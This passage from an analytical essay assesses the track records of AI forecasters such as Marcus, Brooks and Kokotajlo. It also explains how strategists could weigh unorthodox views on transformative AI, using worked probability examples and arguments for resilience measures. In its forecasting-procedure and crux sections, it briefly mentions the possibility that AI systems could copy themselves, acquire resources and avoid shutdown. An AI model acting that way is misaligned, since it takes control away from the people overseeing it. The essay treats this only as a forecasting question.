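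Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, sorted his forecasts by confidence, which makes them more useful. He had high confidence in 17 of them and, by his own count, got 16 right. One was that AI would replace few if any radiologists, which he aimed at Hinton. Another was that no single system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks in 2025. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen those tasks for a bet about the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks the forecast about the ten tasks correct.

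However, about half of the 17 predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or AI making things up. If a well-informed reader had given each of the 17 a 95% chance, we would expect about 16 to come true. The score shows that Marcus wasn't carried away by the excitement of the time, but it doesn't show that he knew more than other informed people.

His financial forecasts did worse. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, and he admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He also suggested, with medium confidence, that the value of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between the spring and October of that year.

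Marcus has also offered to bet on his views. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) writes that he offered Musk a million-dollar bet after Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Musk didn't respond. In August 2026 Musk predicted superhuman AI for all digital work by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another bet, and Musk again didn't respond. The offers suggest that Marcus means what he says, but unaccepted bets don't add to anyone's forecasting record.

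In the largest assessment of Marcus, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of his posts. The models rated more of the checkable claims right than wrong, and his specific technical criticisms did best. But a correct criticism of today's AI can still be a poor guide to next year's. In *Gary Marcus*, a collection of extracts from his blog, Scott Alexander observes that most of the flaws Marcus listed were quickly fixed in later versions.

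Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and has founded several companies, has kept the most systematic record of the six. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most of them, he gave the earliest year he thought the event could happen.

Brooks disagreed strongly with the industry about driverless cars. He collected 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Of these, 18 should have come true by the end of 2025, but none did. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, was in five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he counted this forecast as correct 18 months early because he did not think Waymo could grow fivefold in 2027.

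Brooks says that he was, if anything, too optimistic. People called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also hoped that by now someone would have demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but nobody has.

It's easy to be right with "no earlier than" dates. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for every new technology would have a perfect record so far. Brooks's dates were more informative, because executives were promising the same things many years sooner. But without a date by which he expected each event, we can only tell whether he was too pessimistic.

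He graded two of his own predictions generously. One was that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, which he counts as a success because of large language models. He admits he didn't foresee them, but his own account of how they work makes clear that they are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader would say the next big thing was more deep learning.

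He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere in its service area before 2032. He says that Waymo now has a service in San Francisco that looks and feels like this, eight years early. He doesn't count it as a miss, because remote workers help the cars when they get stuck and the cars can't stop everywhere a human driver could. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. However, when he assessed his forecast about 50 cities, he agreed to count services with remote workers. If he applied that looser standard here, this forecast would probably be a miss.

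### Why graders disagree

A scenario will almost certainly be false if the grader treats it as a single claim. If each of Kokotajlo's 35 claims had an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 260,000. But we would still expect 24 or 25 correct claims, and a strategist who had relied on the scenario would have been well prepared for most of what happened. Graders therefore have to split scenarios into separate claims, and there is no single correct way to do it.

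The reader who graded the 35 claims spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. He marked Kokotajlo wrong for predicting that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as the growth in chatbot users slowed, but another reader thought the prediction was exactly right. He also had an AI model try the same task. It extracted 29 claims, of which he accepted 23, and its marks for correctness differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

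The figure of 65% for AI 2027 also depends on how the predictions are grouped. The AI Futures Project averaged results by category because 7 of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise have dominated. Depending on the type of average, that gives a pace of 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario had AI overtaking the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, this would happen in July 2027, and at 58% it would happen in August 2028, more than a year later.

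Most of these grades also leave out how likely other people thought each event was. Suppose Marcus had given an 80% chance that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024. The market's probability was 24%, so being right would have raised his weight relative to the market's by a factor of 3.3. If he was 99% sure that AI would still make things up and everyone else was 97% sure, being right would have raised his weight by only 2%. He would have needed about 59 such successes to raise his weight as much as the GPT-5 forecast would have.

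People with opposite views can also make the same correct prediction. Marcus predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped" in 2025 but unreliable. Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted that they would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that one agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a website. Both sides can cite this as a success, but it gives us no reason to prefer either side's view of 2027.

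Marking a forecast right or wrong can also hide how close it was. In 2024 the AI commentator Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026, about eight months too late. The researchers whose median date was in the 2050s were much further off, but nobody would mark them wrong in a review of predictions about 2025.

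### Which of their open forecasts deserve weight?

Collier, who considers herself a sensible moderate, told Kokotajlo that "crazy bullish futurists" seem to have been right about AI more often than people like her. Kokotajlo agreed that the moderates "keep getting wrecked". Yet of the 12 predictions about 2025 graded in the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, only one was plainly correct, and nine of the ten failures had expected too much of AI. Both can be true, because people who thought powerful AI was many decades away mostly underestimated the pace of progress, while those who made striking predictions for the next year or two mostly overestimated it. The collection also warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive results.

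Among the six, Hinton and Yudkowsky were right that AI would matter enormously but wrong about particular dates. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner have predicted technology and investment better than politics. The sceptics have been better at predicting how slowly people would adopt AI than at predicting what it would be able to do.

Kokotajlo's record deserves the most weight on AI's abilities over the next few years, because he made many specific claims long before they were popular. In early 2026 his median date for the full automation of coding was 2029. That forecast deserves serious attention even though AI 2027 has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred, since he had already moved his dates back in response. His record supports his views on superintelligence much less. He told Collier that his success with the first story should change her mind by an amount "not zero, but not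 infinite either". He explained that AI 2027 covers fewer years but includes more technological changes of kinds nobody has seen yet.

Aschenbrenner's record is a reason to take his projections of computing power and spending seriously. It gives little support to his forecasts that the US government will launch its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that AI will bring a decisive military advantage, because none of his predictions of that kind have resolved. The evidence so far is against his prediction about open models, on which much of his strategy depends.

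Brooks is the best of the six at predicting when machines will do physical work in homes and streets. He predicts that robot hands will still be "pathetic" compared with human ones in 2036. His record on similar questions is good enough that anyone planning for household robots sooner should have a specific answer to his arguments. Marcus makes much the same prediction about domestic robots, but he often cites Brooks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Marcus's record suggests he is most useful as a check on companies' promises for the coming year, and much less useful when he says that language models will never be able to do something.

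None of these records is much evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within about 30 years at 10 to 20%, and Yudkowsky's estimate is close to 100%. Hinton's judgment about neural networks shows that he understands the technology, and his mistake about radiologists concerned jobs, so neither is closely comparable to a forecast of extinction. If humanity survived those 30 years, that would hardly count against Hinton's forecast, just as a safe century would hardly show which side was right in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate. Survival would count heavily against Yudkowsky's forecast, but only if somebody had built superhuman AI by then.

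## How should a strategist use unorthodox views on transformative AI?

People who allocate money, staff or policy effort have to decide what to do about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, before anyone knows who was right. Track records help with forecasts for the next few years, but the largest claims may never resolve in time for anyone to score them. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a debate between worried experts and sceptics in which an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Nobody will be able to confirm such a collapse, because it had to keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

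Mistakes about transformative AI are also unusually hard to correct. An investor who buys unnecessary protection this year can skip it next year, but a government that prepares too late for superhuman AI may not get a second chance. A government that shuts down a useful industry because of a false alarm may struggle to rebuild it.

### When five voices count as one

Many of the people who publish forecasts about transformative AI know one another, read the same websites and rely on the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people make equally accurate estimates and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. Together they are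 worth this many independent estimates:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Even a thousand would provide less than 1.25 independent ones would, because the total can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. One equally accurate forecaster whose errors were uncorrelated with the group's would add as much information as a full independent estimate.

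The difference is even larger for probabilities. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5% and five people each give it 50%. Each must have seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 19. If they found five separate pieces of evidence, the combined odds are about 130,000 to 1 in favour. If they all read the same essay, the answer is still 50%. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision maker should combine the views of experts who share information. The five forecasts alone don't show which case applies, so the strategist has to ask what evidence each person used.

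*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends asking people how they arrived at their dates for powerful AI, since many took them from someone else. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster reports probabilities close to their own impression, as Gregory Lewis recommends, so that people don't all copy each other.

The consensus can have the same weakness. If nine superforecasters all start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, their forecasts aren't nine independent pieces of evidence against a sudden change.

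### A procedure

1. Turn the view into dated claims. Nobody can score "AI will soon escape our control", but it's possible to score "by the end of 2028, an independent evaluator will report that an AI can copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down". *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about podcast debates on AI risk, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. This is a useful first step, because no forecast can settle a disagreement about values.
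2. Ask for near-term events on which the view differs from the consensus. If both sides expect an event, its arrival says nothing about which of them to believe.
3. Record both sides' probabilities before the event. Each side should also say how likely the larger outcome would be if the event happened, and how likely if it didn't.
4. Recalibrate the forecasts where a record exists, and only for the subjects it covers.
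5. Sort the possible decisions by cost and by how easily they can be reversed. A small probability can justify a cheap measure that someone can cancel next year. An expensive and permanent one needs much better evidence, unless waiting would itself do permanent damage.
6. Write down in advance what would raise or lower the weight on each view, and by how much. Otherwise both sides will probably explain any outcome as what they expected all along.

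### The search for events that would change minds

Near-term events that would test views about AI risk are hard to find. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Every two weeks, participants from opposite sides met in pairs by video call and had to summarise each other's views.

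Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into quick questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four others. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. From these estimates, the researchers calculated how much learning the answer to each question would change a person's mind on average, and how much it would narrow the gap between two people's views. Both measures take into account how likely the event is, so a shocking event scores poorly if nobody expects it to happen.

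The best question was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Such a conclusion would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. For a typical pair with opposite views, the answer would on average narrow a gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one. Most of that narrowing would come from worried participants lowering their estimates because no such conclusion had been reached.

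Eight weeks of discussion also changed little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lasting disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Scientists who work through disagreements with their rivals report more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted and 24% said they hadn't, while most of the others said it was complicated.

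The median participant on either side would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe in response to several popular indicators, including American economic growth above 4% a year and a law requiring tests of AI systems before release. The most informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. A strategist who sees a whole group change its mind should therefore look for the evidence behind the change and count it once, however many people announce it.

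One of the questions, whether AI would solve any of a list of famous mathematics problems by 2030, was settled in September 2026 by OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The list included the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, so the sceptics' weight on questions like this one should double relative to the worried group's. But even this major achievement barely affects the dispute about catastrophe. The median worried participant had put the risk at 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

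Quick forecasts can also get the direction of an effect wrong. One question concerned two separate AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said these would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe to 37%. When the group had an hour to think about a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt that such conditional forecasts are robust. A strategist shouldn't base a plan on a warning sign that somebody suggested in a short meeting.

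The two groups were closer on some larger questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But they disagreed about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Several sceptics still considered the risk worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

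### Three views and three decisions

Whether two such different probabilities really lead to the same decision depends on what protection costs. Suppose an unorthodox forecaster gives some disruptive event a 50% chance, the consensus gives it 5% and a sceptic gives it 1%. A strategist assigns them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and takes the weighted average:

0.1 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%

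The event would cause a loss of 100. Any one of three available measures would prevent the whole loss. They cost 2, 8 and 30, so they are worth buying if the event's probability is above 2%, 8% and 30% respectively. The table shows the average gain from buying each one, depending on whose probability is right.

| Cost of measure | Unorthodox view right | Consensus right | Sceptic right | Weighted average |
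|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +48 | +3 | −1 | +7.1 |
| 8 | +42 | −3 | −7 | +1.1 |
| 30 | +20 | −25 | −29 | −20.9 |

The strategist should buy the cheapest measure even without giving the unorthodox view any weight, because the average would still be 4.6% if that weight went to the consensus. The most expensive measure would make sense only if the unorthodox view had more than 56% of the weight. Only the measure that costs 8 depends on the disputed number. With the sceptic's weight held at 0.1, it becomes worthwhile once the unorthodox weight passes about 0.08. (It also depends on the formula, since a log-odds pool would give 5.7% and reject it. The linear pool suits forecasters who have seen much the same evidence.)

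For two of these three decisions, arguing over whether an unorthodox forecaster deserves a weight of 0.05 or 0.15 would waste a committee's time.

A near-term event on which the forecasters disagree can help with the remaining decision. Suppose the unorthodox forecaster gives an event next year a 60% chance, the consensus gives it 20% and the sceptic 5%. If it happens, the unorthodox forecaster's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.27 under Bayes' rule, and the weighted average rises to 17%. If it doesn't, that weight falls to 0.05 and the average to 6.8%, so the measure that costs 8 is no longer worth buying.

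The strategist might therefore do better to wait. Buying now brings an average gain of 1.1, while buying only after the warning sign brings about 2.0, provided the price stays the same and the main event doesn't come first. If more than about a quarter of the danger falls within the waiting period, buying now is better.

The strategist can also decide in advance when the most expensive measure would become justified. Two unrelated warning signs of this strength would raise the average to 29%, just short of the 30% needed, and a third would raise it to 40%. A government could draft the necessary law now and agree not to enact it until the average reaches 30%.

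### The same rule for sceptics and alarmists

A strategist should apply the same procedure to unorthodox sceptics as to unorthodox alarmists. "Language models will never do this" is as impossible to score as "disaster is coming", and a famous success in correctly calling something overhyped is no better evidence than a famous success in predicting a crash.

However, a little trust in the alarmist moves the average much further than the same trust in the sceptic, because the alarmist is 45 percentage points from the consensus and the sceptic only four. In the example, raising the unorthodox weight from 0.05 to 0.1 is enough to justify the measure that costs 8. To reverse that decision by taking weight from the consensus, the sceptic's weight would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.38. The alarmist's larger influence is reasonable if the alarmist gave an honest number, but the strategist should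 check that number with particular care.

Alarmists can be checked faster than sceptics if they commit to near-term forecasts. Suppose a forecaster keeps giving 50% to unrelated events to which the consensus gives 5%. On average, it takes about three questions for the forecaster to gain a factor of 10 in weight relative to the consensus if the forecaster is right, and about five to lose as much if the consensus is right. A sceptic who correctly says 1% where the consensus says 5% needs about 93 questions to gain the same factor.

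A strategist should ask a sceptic for forecasts about things that most people expect to happen, because these test the sceptic much faster. If the consensus is a 60% chance that AI will do a certain job by 2028 and the sceptic says 5%, about three questions like that would be enough for the test.

### Manipulation, wasted effort and old mistakes

If a strategist is known to listen to extreme views, people have a reason to exaggerate. A fixed weight limits the damage. With a weight of 0.1, the unorthodox forecaster in the example can't push the average above 14.1% even by claiming to be certain, so exaggeration can't justify the measure that costs 30. But any forecast above 39% would justify the measure that costs 8, so a forecaster who honestly believed 30% might be tempted to exaggerate. An advocate could also get around the limit by repeatedly warning of new catastrophes. The strategist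 therefore needs to limit total spending on unorthodox warnings as well as each forecaster's weight.

When several organisations can each act alone, a harmful action needs only one of them to misjudge it. Suppose ten foundations independently consider a harmful project that can't be undone, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. There is about a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* argues that rational decision makers can manage this problem by allowing for what others may have concluded. A foundation that is alone in wanting to act should ask why the other nine declined.

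False alarms also use up attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. An office that investigates every prediction about AI could similarly become too busy to notice the one that matters.

But ignoring unorthodox views has also been a mistake. Most AI researchers once dismissed neural networks, and superforecasters later thought AI was very unlikely to win an Olympiad gold medal. Anyone who planned only for what the consensus expected had less time to prepare. A strategist can avoid repeating that mistake by giving unorthodox views a small weight and a limited budget, and by using forecasts with specific dates. The strategist doesn't need to believe the forecaster, but does need to write down what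 evidence would be a reason to do so.

### Measures that suit several views

Some measures are worth taking whichever forecaster turns out to be right. Many of these build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include fixing software flaws quickly, detecting epidemics early and keeping backup systems for electricity and hospitals.

People with quite different expectations about AI recommend making society more resilient to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) is more concerned with systems that approach or exceed human abilities. It also recommends strengthening society's capacity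 to adapt, because many existing approaches concentrate on controlling what AI systems can do.

Such a measure can appeal to opposing camps. Suppose one costs 1 and would halve the loss from the disruptive event if the consensus or the sceptic is right about AI. If the unorthodox forecaster is right, the AI is so powerful that the measure prevents only a twentieth of the loss. With a potential loss of 100, the average net gain is 1.5 under both the unorthodox view and the consensus, while the sceptic's view implies an average net loss of 0.5. If the same spending also prevents ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics that would have caused average losses of 0.6, its benefits exceed its cost under all three views, and the strategist can go ahead without deciding who is right.

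The camps disagree much more about drastic measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets out the disadvantages of extraordinary restrictions and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of *AI as Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, summarises the original essay as warning that drastic steps to control superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The critic thinks AI could be far more transformative than the original essay allows. If so, delaying drastic steps could be the worse mistake.

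Resilience measures such as better hospitals and backup power are of little use to someone who is nearly certain that superhuman AI will kill everyone. That person will want to slow or stop AI development instead, which Kapoor and colleagues observe is the focus of some of the industry's strongest critics. A strategist who spends the whole budget on resilience therefore implicitly gives that view almost no weight. That may be the right decision, but the strategist should write down the reasons for it and the events that would change it, just as they should for a decision to spend the money on a pause.
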